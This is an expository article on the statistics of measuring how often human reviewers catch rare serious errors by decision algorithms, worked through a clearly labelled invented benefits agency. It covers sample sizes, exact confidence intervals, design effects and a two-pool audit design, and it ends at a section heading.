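# Measuring how often human reviewers catch serious algorithmic errors when such errors are rare: sample size and cost

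## What the capture rate is and why rare errors hide it

The capture rate is the share of an algorithm's serious errors that a human reviewer corrects. It matters wherever an institution uses software to make or propose decisions about benefit claims, loans, job applications or medical scans, and then has a person review them. The usual argument for this arrangement, called human oversight, is that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. Few institutions know how often reviewers do notice.

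Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to detect and address anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output) and override that output (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording of 27 July 2026). It does not require anyone to measure the capture rate. A caseworker may have the training, the information and the override button and still let most errors through. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that operators will inevitably detect anomalies. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

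### Error detection as an aim of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge human oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. People can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person corrects the bad outputs and trusts the good ones well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

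The capture rate measures how often reviewers catch serious errors, which is narrower than how much harm they prevent. Two offices could each catch 60% of serious errors while one of them misses the worst. The rate also does not distinguish between several ways of failing. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and then have both the authority and a practicable way to act. Review can fail at any of these steps. A manager who sees a low capture rate knows that something needs repair, which is more than most institutions know at present, but not which step to fix.

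Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight as an open question. Part of the reason is cost. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests. At one end is a checklist, with which an auditor asks whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office that catches no errors could pass. At the other end, an investigator watches overseers at work to establish whether they detect erroneous outputs and override them accurately. This takes money and specialist skill, the results may not carry over to another setting, and some requirements, such as fairness, have no clear ground truth to test against. The legal paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* nevertheless asks for this harder kind of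 evidence, calling for a continuous and rigorous assessment of how effective human control is. Studies of public-sector AI do not always supply it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, examined which outputs reach a reviewer but did not test how well reviewers deal with them.

### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and a caseworker reviews each one. The agency and all its figures are hypothetical.

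A serious error is a wrong algorithmic decision that would do substantial harm if left standing. The agency sets the exact definition before it studies anything. For example, it might count every wrong refusal that costs a household more than a month's benefit. The algorithm makes 1,000 serious errors a year in one million decisions, so the error prevalence, the share of all algorithmic decisions that are serious errors, is 0.1%.

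An override is a case in which the caseworker changes the algorithm's decision. Caseworkers override 20,000 decisions a year and leave the other 980,000 unchanged. The unchanged cases make up the accepted pile. Caseworkers catch 600 of the serious errors and miss 400. Suppose, for simplicity, that overriding a serious error always corrects it, so all 400 missed errors are in the accepted pile.

| | Override | Accepted | Total |
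|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious error | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| No serious error | 19,400 | 979,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The capture rate is 600 divided by 1,000, or 60%. The agency's managers can't calculate it because their records show only the bottom row of the table, not the four counts above it.

Other fields need a similar table. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, recommends that evaluators distinguish machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases the reviewer passed on for a ruling. The capture rate does not measure errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct decisions.

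### Why the agency's own figures do not give the capture rate

The most readily available figure is the override rate, the share of all decisions that caseworkers change. Here it is 20,000 in 1,000,000, or 2%. Only 600 of the 20,000 overrides, or 3%, concern serious errors. The remaining 19,400 may be small corrections, differences of judgement or mistakes by the caseworker. With the bottom row of the table unchanged, the override rate would be 2% whether the overrides included 990 of the 1,000 serious errors (a capture rate of 99%) or only ten (a capture rate of 1%).

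The override rate limits the possible capture rate when there are fewer overrides than errors. If caseworkers made only 500 overrides, they could have caught at most 500 of the 1,000 errors, a capture rate of 50%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses the extreme case, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. It recommends comparing the override rate with that error rate. This comparison can expose a reviewer who does nothing, but the invented agency overrides at twenty times its error prevalence, so it would pass whether its capture rate was 1% or 99%.

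*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that effective oversight requires both causal power, the ability to change or stop what the system does, and epistemic access, the knowledge needed for an informed decision. Twenty thousand overrides are good evidence that caseworkers have causal power and use it, but hardly any evidence that they know which decisions most need changing.

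Trends in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If it falls from 2% to 1% over a year, the algorithm may have improved, or the caseworkers may have become less willing to challenge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say that a declining rate of disagreement with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, may be a sign of growing acquiescence. A rise is ambiguous too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends qualitative review of cases alongside the metric.

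The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists "error detection rate" and "override frequency" as separate indicators and has institutions record and analyse every override. Suppose the invented agency did this and found all 600 serious errors that its caseworkers had caught. It still could not calculate the capture rate, because it would not know how many serious errors there had been to catch.

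*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines *V* as the number of outputs, *p* as the probability that an output is wrong and *d* as the share of errors that reviewers detect. The institution observes *Vpd* errors, and *Vp*(1 − *d*) go undetected. For the invented agency, counting serious errors only, *Vpd* is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 600, and 400 go undetected. The agency would also observe 600 if the algorithm made 6,000 serious errors (*p* = 0.006) and caseworkers caught a tenth of them (*d* = 0.1), but the missed errors would then affect 5,400 people. It would observe the same number if the algorithm made exactly 600 serious errors and caseworkers caught them all. Because *p* and *d* are both unknown, the agency cannot determine either from the overrides alone, however closely it studies them.

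Complaints can't reliably supply the missing count. People harmed by missed errors are in the accepted pile, so their complaints would come from the right cases, but most of what decides whether someone complains is unrelated to the capture rate. People may not know the procedure, or may fear that an objection will count against them, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* observes. They may also be unable to tell that anything went wrong. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on solely automated decisions from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a loan applicant, who may need to know what data the lender processed and what risk factors the system identified before being able to challenge the outcome.

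Suppose that one in twenty of the 400 people with missed errors complains. The agency receives 20 justified complaints against a million decisions, which suggests that its reviewers catch nearly all errors. But it would also receive 20 if there were only 40 missed errors and half of those affected complained. With 600 errors caught, the capture rate would then be about 94%. According to the ICO, the system may have a problem if human reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them. However, a low number of complaints does not rule out many unnoticed errors.

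Caseworkers also cannot learn from experience how often they miss serious errors. On average, one in every thousand cases at the agency contains a serious error, and nobody tells caseworkers about the ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues add that rare events are among the situations that automation leaves people least prepared for, so there is some reason to expect caseworkers to perform poorly on these errors.

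### The three facts about each case

To place a case in the table, the agency needs to know what the algorithm decided, what the caseworker did, and what the right decision was.

The algorithm's decision and the caseworker's action are easy to establish, provided that the case system keeps the original output when a caseworker changes it. "Accepted" in a log means only that the decision stood, and the caseworker may or may not have examined it. In its work on recruitment, the ICO describes a hiring manager who rejects candidates with a click because of a low automated score, but properly weighs up the successful candidates' responses. This difference in scrutiny doesn't affect the capture rate, because an error counts as missed whether the caseworker accepted it without examining it or studied it and misjudged it.

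Establishing whether the algorithm's decision was a serious error is expensive because it takes a re-check, a fresh and more thorough examination of the case. At the invented agency, a re-check takes 2 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, so it costs $120. Re-checking the whole year's caseload would take 2,000,000 hours and cost $120 million.

Even then the answer is a judgement, and competent people may differ over it. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error at all and 0.16 on whether it carried moderate or severe potential harm. These values may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because kappa tends to run low when most items are of one kind,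 and the study had already picked out all 50 cases as errors. They are still low enough to show why the agency must settle its definition before it sees the results. If it decided afterwards that 100 of its 400 missed errors had not been serious, its capture rate would rise from 60% to 67% (600 out of 900), even though the reviewers' work had not changed.

### What a small sample leaves open

Any agency will re-check a sample of cases rather than a million, and which cases the sample contains will depend partly on chance. Statisticians use two ideas to describe the effect of chance.

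A confidence interval is a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the sample. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI code review, reports that a second AI model re-examined 40 verdicts and agreed with all 40. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is still about 7%, because at a true rate of 7%, 40 agreements in a row would occur about one time in twenty. If the invented agency re-checked 40 randomly chosen accepted cases and found no missed errors, then by the same calculation as many as 7% of its 980,000 accepted decisions, close to 70,000, could still be serious errors. With 600 errors caught, the capture rate could be anything from under 1% to 100%.

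Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a problem of a given size when the problem is real. Suppose the agency's director believes the capture rate is 90%. An analyst plans to trace ten serious errors and reject the director's figure if caseworkers caught six or fewer. If the director is right, this would happen in only about one in 80 such studies, so the rule would rarely reject a correct figure. If the true rate is actually 60%, caseworkers would catch six or fewer about 62% of the time, so the study's power is 62%. In the other 38% of cases, the analyst would have no grounds for rejecting a claim that is badly wrong.

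When one decision in a thousand is a serious error, a plain random sample needs about 10,000 re-checks to find ten serious errors on average. At this agency, that would take 20,000 hours of work and cost $1.2 million. The other 9,990 or so re-checks would find no serious error, so they would provide no information about whether caseworkers catch such errors.

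## How many cases a plain random sample needs

A plain random sample gives every decision in the caseload the same chance of selection, whether the caseworker accepted or overrode it. Sampling overrides and acceptances separately is a different design that needs a different calculation. At the invented agency, a plain random sample of 10,000 cases would contain only about ten serious errors, too few to estimate reliably how often caseworkers catch them. To find a large enough sample size, the agency works out how many serious errors the sample must contain, and then how many cases it must re-check to find that many.

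### From errors to cases

Let the sample contain *E* serious errors, and score each one 1 if the caseworker caught it and 0 if not. The average score is the sample's capture rate. If the true capture rate is *C*, a single score has a variance of *C*(1 − *C*), and the average of *E* independent scores has a variance of *C*(1 − *C*)/*E*. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a sample's capture rate typically misses the true one. Unless *E* is small, about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. An agency that wants to be within a margin *d* therefore sets 1.96 standard errors equal to *d* and solves for the number of errors:

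errors needed = *z*² × *C*(1 − *C*) / *d*²

Here *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. With a capture rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 92.2, so the agency needs 93 serious errors. The other step is a division:

cases needed = errors needed / error prevalence

At a prevalence of 0.001, 93 errors take about 93,000 re-checks, which at $120 each would cost about $11.2 million.

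N. M. Buderer published this method in 1996 for studies that estimate a medical test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies. The capture rate is the same kind of ratio, with serious errors in place of disease and the caseworker in place of the test. Furnival-Adams, López and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, used the method to plan a study in Mozambique of whether briefly trained field-workers could recognise scabies. They assumed a sensitivity of 85% and a prevalence of 25%, and calculated that they needed 192 participants, of whom about 48 would have the disease. If scabies had affected one person in a thousand, finding 48 cases would have taken 48,000 examinations.

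Only cases that contain errors make the estimated catch rate more precise. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain what a classifier is meant to find. The sample size for estimating the share of these that the classifier finds is 300.

The table gives the number of re-checks for a capture rate of 60% at 95% confidence.

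| Error prevalence | Margin of 10 points (93 errors) | Margin of 5 points (369 errors) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | 1,860 | 7,380 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 36,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93,000 | 369,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 930,000 | 3,690,000 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample, as Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) note in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*. The confidence level matters less: by their multipliers, a 90% level needs about 0.70 times the sample that a 95% level needs, and a 99% level needs about 1.75 times. The agency would need about 65 errors at 90% or about 160 at 99%, instead of 93 at 95%.

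The sample in the last row is hardly practical to collect. An agency that makes a million decisions a year, with a serious error in 1 of every 10,000, has only 100 serious errors a year. It would have to re-check every decision for nearly four years to find 369.

These figures treat one year's errors as a sample of what the same review process would produce over a longer period. If the agency cares only about this year's 1,000 errors, it needs fewer cases, because a sample that covers much of the caseload leaves less to chance. The required sample falls from 93,000 cases to about 85,000 for the 10-point margin, and from 369,000 to about 270,000 for the 5-point margin. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to re-check samples of hand-labelled data, cites a rule of thumb that this correction is negligible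 when the sample is under a tenth of the whole. The agency's 93,000-case sample is just under a tenth of the caseload, and its 369,000-case sample is well over.

### Two guesses the formula requires

The agency has to assume a capture rate and an error prevalence before the study begins, even though it is running the study to learn the capture rate.

A wrong guess about the capture rate has a limited effect if it is too close to 50%, where *C*(1 − *C*) is largest. Assuming 50% gives 97 errors, only four more than assuming 60%. Guessing too high is riskier because it can make the sample too small. An agency that assumed 90% would plan for 35 errors, and if the true rate were 60%, its margin would be about 16 points instead of 10.

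There is no such safe value to assume for prevalence. If serious errors are half as common as the agency thinks, it will find about 47 of them in 93,000 re-checks, and the margin of error will be about 14 points. Even if the agency is right about prevalence, 93 is only the average, and nearly half of such samples would contain fewer errors. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 93, it would need to re-check about 105,000 cases.

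### Published tables for medical tests

*An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) has tables of sample sizes for studies of medical tests. The largest figure for tests intended to diagnose disease is 26,580 subjects. It assumes that 5% of subjects have the disease, that the test's sensitivity is 70%, and that the 95% confidence interval has a total width of 5 percentage points (2.5 either side). Buderer's formula would give about 25,800. Bujang's figure is slightly larger because it uses the exact interval described below.

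The next table shows how quickly the required sample size falls as the margin widens. The last column gives the sample size needed for the same number of diseased subjects at the agency's prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

| Margin either side | Subjects at 5% prevalence (Bujang) | Of whom diseased | Cases at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 points | 26,580 | 1,329 | 1,329,000 |
| 5 points | 6,820 | 341 | 341,000 |
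| 10 points | 1,780 | 89 | 89,000 |

At the agency, the precision behind the figure of 26,580 would take more cases than there are in a year.

A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* (Domingo, Satyagraha and colleagues, 2013) shows both steps for tests of an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes certain malaria drugs dangerous. For an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, it lists 264 people with the deficiency and a total sample of 2,640 at 10% prevalence, 1,760 at 15% and 1,320 at 20%. Bujang's tables imply the same 264. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 264,000.

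Bujang advises against recruiting very large samples just to show that a test has a sensitivity of 70%, and would reserve such studies for tests that earlier evidence suggests are excellent. This is sensible for test developers, who can abandon a mediocre test. It applies poorly to human review, because the agency already relies on its caseworkers and would want to know if they were catching only 60% of serious errors.

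All these numbers depend on conditions that an agency may not meet. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, India's veterinary epidemiology institute, lists them: the researcher applies the reference standard (here, the re-check) to every subject, regardless of the test result; the reference standard is always correct; the subjects are independent and representative of the population; and the stated prevalence is correct. An agency that re-checked only overrides would break the first condition. According to the calculator's notes, such partial checking inflates apparent sensitivity. Here it would rise to 100%, because every missed error is among the cases reviewers accepted.

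### Comparing two review procedures

Buderer's formula gives the sample size for estimating a single rate. Malhotra and Indrayan caution that their chart, which uses the formula, should not be used to test a hypothesis because it does not account for the risk of missing a real difference. An agency that wants to know whether a new review procedure works better than the old one needs a larger sample.

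Suppose the old procedure catches 60% of serious errors and the new one 70%, and the agency assigns cases at random to one or the other. The errors needed in each arm are

(*z* + *z*′)² × [*C*₁(1 − *C*₁) + *C*₂(1 − *C*₂)] / (*C*₁ − *C*₂)²

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two capture rates and *z*′ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. This comes to 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 errors per arm. At the agency's prevalence that is 353,000 cases per arm and 706,000 in total, more than seven times the sample for estimating one rate with a margin of 10 points.

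Part of the increase comes from having two uncertain numbers. The variance of a difference between independent samples is the sum of their variances (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). With 173 errors per arm, the margin of error on the difference would be 10 points. But a true difference of 10 points would then go undetected about half the time, because random variation would put the observed difference below that margin. Raising the power from 50% to 80% roughly doubles the sample again, and a power of 90% would take 473 errors per arm.

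This agency cannot feasibly detect smaller improvements. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 65% one with 80% power takes about 1,468 serious errors per arm, or 2,936 in total. Finding that many would take nearly three years, even if the agency re-checked every case.

Bowyer and colleagues also describe paired samples, in which each observation under one condition has a counterpart under the other. The agency could have two caseworkers review each sampled case, one under each procedure and neither seeing the other's decision. If both procedures catch mostly the same errors, much of the random variation cancels out. If the new procedure alone catches 15% of serious errors and the old one alone catches 5%, the difference is still 10 points, but about 150 errors in total are enough for 80% power. The agency would then need 150,000 re-checks instead of 706,000, plus a second review of each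 sampled case. The reduction depends on how often both procedures catch the same errors, which the agency is unlikely to know in advance. If whether one procedure catches an error were unrelated to whether the other does, the agency would need about 353 errors, half the total for separate arms.

### Results by subgroup

Reviewers who catch 60% of errors overall might catch 75% in housing claims and 30% in disability claims, and managers will want to know about such differences. Estimating the capture rate for each subgroup with a margin of 10 points requires 93 errors from that subgroup. For five benefit types of equal size and equal error prevalence, the total is 465 errors and 465,000 cases.

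The catch rate is harder to measure for a small group of cases. If disability claims make up 5% of the caseload and are no more error-prone than the rest, a random sample of 93,000 cases will contain about five serious errors in disability claims, and the whole year's caseload will contain only 50. Sampling disability claims alone would spare the agency many irrelevant re-checks, but a year's claims would still not contain the 93 errors needed.

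Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, which evaluated a test for 22 respiratory targets at once. The study protocol used Buderer's method and assumed an average prevalence of 10% per target. The resulting 1,482 usable specimens were plenty for the common infections, but ten of the 22 targets appeared in 18 specimens or fewer, too few for an adequate estimate, and three of those appeared in none. For one parainfluenza virus, the new test agreed with the comparison test on all five positive specimens, yet the lower end of the 95% interval was 56.6%, below the 80% that the protocol required. The team had set aside stored and laboratory-prepared specimens for rare targets and reported those results separately, because such specimens did not represent ordinary patients.

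### Confidence intervals when there are few errors

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, is the sample's capture rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If reviewers catch four of five errors, it runs from 45% to 115%. If they catch all five, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that five cases leave no uncertainty.

Both absurdities arise because the formula assumes that sample results follow a bell curve centered on the true value, and estimates the width of that curve from the sample itself. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples. But when there are few errors, or the capture rate is near 0% or 100%, the distribution is lopsided and the estimated width can be far too small.

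Suppose a sample contains ten errors and caseworkers catch 90% of errors on average. They will catch all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Each time, the agency would report an interval of exactly 100%, which excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time. In Anglin's simulations, Wald intervals at high rates and sample sizes below 50 often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% or less. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. With 100 observations, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

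The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the probabilities of catching each possible number of errors instead of a bell curve. Suppose caseworkers caught six of ten errors. If the true capture rate were 20%, they would catch six or more less than 1% of the time, so 20% is too low to be credible. If it were 50%, they would do so about 38% of the time, so 50% remains plausible. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of catching six or more is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of catching six or fewer is 2.5%. Here the limits are 26% and 88%, so the agency can say only that the capture rate lies somewhere between them.

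In practice nobody searches for these limits by hand. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives them as quantiles of the beta distribution, a standard function in statistical software. For *x* errors caught out of *n*, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. (When none or all are caught, one limit is simply 0% or 100%.)

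Statisticians call this interval exact, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, not exactly 95%. Caseworkers catch whole numbers of errors, so the probabilities move in jumps, and the method makes the interval wide enough that coverage never falls below 95%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that many regard it as the gold standard, but that it is generally considered too conservative unless the sample is large. The Wilson interval is narrower. It pulls the estimate towards 50% as much as adding about four observations, half of them successes, would. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, Klie and colleagues prefer the exact interval because it errs on the side of caution, and Anglin finds either reasonable.

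The exact interval is more cautious, so it seems the better choice for an agency that must not overstate how well its safeguards work. For a margin of 10 points, it requires about 100 errors instead of 93. Both methods give wide intervals when there are very few errors. If caseworkers catch five out of five, the Wilson interval starts at 57% and the exact interval at 48%.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a sample turns up none of what the agency is looking for. If a share *p* of all cases are serious errors, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

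(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. (It is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk at the upper end. The upper limit of a two-sided exact interval would be about 3.7/*n*.)

An agency that re-checked 3,000 random cases and found no serious errors could conclude that probably no more than 0.1% of its cases contain one. For the invented agency, 0.1% is 1,000 serious errors a year, which is the number it has.

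The same rule applies to the share of serious errors that caseworkers miss. If they caught all 60 serious errors in a sample, their true miss rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. Showing a capture rate above 95% therefore takes at least about 60 serious errors, which requires about 60,000 re-checks. With a sample that small, caseworkers must catch every serious error, and a team with a true capture rate of 99% would do that only about 55% of the time.

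### When the same reviewer handles several errors

So far we have counted each serious error as independent evidence. But some caseworkers are more careful than others, so five errors that went to one person provide less information about the overall catch rate than five that went to five people. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this.

Let each reviewer handle *m* of the serious errors in the sample. As before, each error scores 1 or 0 with variance *C*(1 − *C*), which can be written *v*. Two errors handled by the same reviewer have a correlation of *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, so their covariance is *ρv*. A reviewer's total score adds up *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

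*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρv* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If the errors were independent, the formula would give *mv*. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, equals 1 when reviewers do not differ (*ρ* = 0) and *m* when each reviewer catches either everything or nothing (*ρ* = 1). In the second case, five errors seen by the same reviewer provide only as much information as one.

With five errors per reviewer and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The agency then needs about 130 errors instead of 93, which requires about 130,000 re-checks. With only 93 errors, its margin would be nearly 12 points. At a capture rate of 60%, a *ρ* of 0.1 means that individual reviewers' capture rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a typical good reviewer might catch 75% of errors and a typical poor one 45%. If reviewers handle unequal numbers of errors, the average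 is a reasonable value for *m*, according to Anglin.

Here *m* is the number of serious errors per reviewer in the sample, not the number of cases. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer with five serious errors in the sample handled about 5,000 of the sampled cases. Wrongly using 5,000 as *m* would give a design effect of about 501. A plain random sample spread over hundreds of reviewers will usually contain only one or two serious errors from each, so the design effect will be close to 1.

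In a small office, differences between reviewers can dominate the sample size calculation. With ten reviewers and *ρ* = 0.1, every error added to the sample raises *m* and therefore the design effect. More cases cannot make up for having observed only ten people, so a margin of 10 points would take about 1,064 errors, more than the agency has in a year. This matters if the agency wants to predict how well future reviewers will do under the same procedure. If it wants to know only how its present ten perform, it can estimate each one's capture rate and weight the rates by the share of errors each reviewer handles. The differences between reviewers then add no sampling error, because all ten are already in the study.

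## Looking for missed errors among accepted decisions

The agency's logs record which decisions caseworkers overrode and which they accepted, but a simple random sample doesn't use this information. Serious errors are much more common among overrides (600 of 20,000 cases, or about 1 in 33) than among accepted decisions (400 of 980,000, or 1 in 2,450). A two-pool design samples overrides and accepted decisions separately, at different rates, and then combines the results.

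### Combining two samples

Suppose the agency re-checks 2,000 of its 20,000 overrides and finds 60 serious errors. Each re-checked override stands for ten in the caseload (its sampling weight), so the agency estimates that caseworkers caught 600 errors. It also re-checks 49,000 acceptances and finds 20 serious errors. Each of those cases stands for 20, so the estimate of missed errors is 400. The capture rate is then

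caught / (caught + missed) = 600 / (600 + 400) = 60%

The weights matter. An analyst who simply pooled the 80 errors would report that caseworkers had caught 60 of them, or 75%.

The precision of the estimate depends on the coefficient of variation (CV) of each count, which is the standard error of the estimate divided by the true count. If the estimate of 400 missed errors has a standard error of 80, its CV is 0.2. With *C* for the capture rate, as before,

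variance of the estimated capture rate ≈ [*C*(1 − *C*)]² × (CV² of caught + CV² of missed)

To see where this comes from, suppose the agency overestimates the missed errors by a small proportion *x*. Its capture rate then comes out too low by about *C*(1 − *C*)*x*. For example, estimating 440 missed errors instead of 400 lowers the capture rate from 60% to 57.7%, a drop of 2.3 points, and the approximation gives 0.24 × 10% = 2.4 points. Overestimating the caught errors by the same proportion raises the rate by about the same amount. The two samples are independent, so the variances add.

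If a share *p* of the cases in a pool contain serious errors, a count estimated from *n* re-checks has a CV² of (1 − *p*)/(*np*). When errors are rare, this is close to one divided by the number of errors found. For example, finding 25 missed errors gives a CV² of about 1/25 and a CV of about 0.2.

### The best split for the agency

For a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, the standard error must be 0.1/1.96, or about 0.051. Dividing its square by [0.6 × 0.4]² leaves 0.0452 as the largest permissible sum of the two CV² terms. Call this limit *K*. Let *a* be (1 − *p*)/*p* for the overrides, which is 32.3, and *b* the same quantity for the acceptances, which is 2,449. If every re-check costs the same, the cheapest design has

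overrides re-checked = √*a* × (√*a* + √*b*) / *K*

acceptances re-checked = √*b* × (√*a* + √*b*) / *K*

This means re-checking about 6,900 overrides and 60,400 acceptances, or roughly 67,000 decisions, compared with 93,000 for a simple random sample with the same margin of error.

| | Plain random sample | Two-pool design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overrides re-checked | 1,860 | 6,900 |
| Acceptances re-checked | 91,140 | 60,400 |
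| Caught errors found, on average | 56 | 207 |
| Missed errors found, on average | 37 | 25 |
| Cost at $120 a re-check | $11.2 million | $8.1 million |

The two-pool design finds fewer missed errors than the plain sample, but nearly four times as many caught ones. Finding one caught error takes about 33 re-checks, or $4,000, while finding one missed error takes 2,450 re-checks on average, or $294,000. The design saves only 28% because sampling the overrides more heavily doesn't make missed errors easier to find.

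The split does not have to be exact. Re-checking 10,000 overrides instead of 6,900 would raise the total number of re-checks by only about 1,000. Even if the agency knew from its own records exactly how many errors its caseworkers had caught, it would need to re-check about 54,000 acceptances, at a cost of $6.5 million. As with the plain sample, these figures assume the year is a sample of a longer-running process. For this year's errors alone, the two-pool design would take about 62,000 re-checks and the plain sample about 85,000.

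The agency must still guess both error rates in advance, but a wrong guess about missed errors does little harm, while a wrong guess about caught errors matters more. If caseworkers catch 600 errors a year, the margin from this sample never exceeds about 11 points, however many errors they miss. When they miss few, the agency estimates that number poorly, but the capture rate is high and *C*(1 − *C*) is small, which limits the margin. If caseworkers caught only 300 errors and missed 200, the capture rate would still be 60%, but the margin would grow to 14 points.

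### How an almost clean accepted pile can hide poor review

A manager who learns that only 1 in 2,450 accepted decisions is seriously wrong may conclude that the caseworkers are doing well. The conclusion doesn't follow. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, examine systems that send a language model's most doubtful answers for review and release the rest. They prove an identity between the share of errors that such a system selects for review and the error rate among the answers it releases. The proof is only counting, so it also holds with overrides in place of the selected answers:

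residual error rate = error prevalence × (1 − *C*) / (1 − share of cases overridden)

The residual error rate is the share of accepted decisions that are serious errors. For the agency, it is 0.001 × 0.4 / 0.98, or 1 in 2,450. Multiplying the top of this fraction by the number of cases gives the number of missed errors, and multiplying the bottom by it gives the number of accepted decisions.

The next table keeps the 1,000 serious errors and 20,000 overrides fixed and varies only the capture rate.

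| Capture rate | Missed errors | Residual error rate | Accepted decisions free of serious error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 in 980 | 99.898% |
| 30% | 700 | 1 in 1,400 | 99.929% |
| 60% | 400 | 1 in 2,450 | 99.959% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 9,800 | 99.990% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 98,000 | 99.999% |

Even if caseworkers caught no serious errors, 99.9% of the decisions they accepted would be free of them, because the algorithm makes so few. A low rate of serious errors among accepted decisions may therefore be due mostly to the algorithm's accuracy.

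Comparisons between offices can mislead for the same reason. A second office could have the same caseload and number of overrides, but an algorithm that makes only 400 serious errors a year and caseworkers who catch none of them. Its residual rate would also be 1 in 2,450. A third office, whose algorithm makes 4,000 serious errors and whose caseworkers catch 3,600, would have the same residual rate with a capture rate of 90%. Gulati and Wunder advise comparing residual rates only within the same population. They add that once the prevalence and the share selected for review are fixed, the residual rate determines the share of errors caught, so reporting both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

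Even if an audit of 3,000 accepted decisions found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on missed errors at 980 and the lower limit on the capture rate at 38%.

### Why an audit cannot avoid the accepted pile

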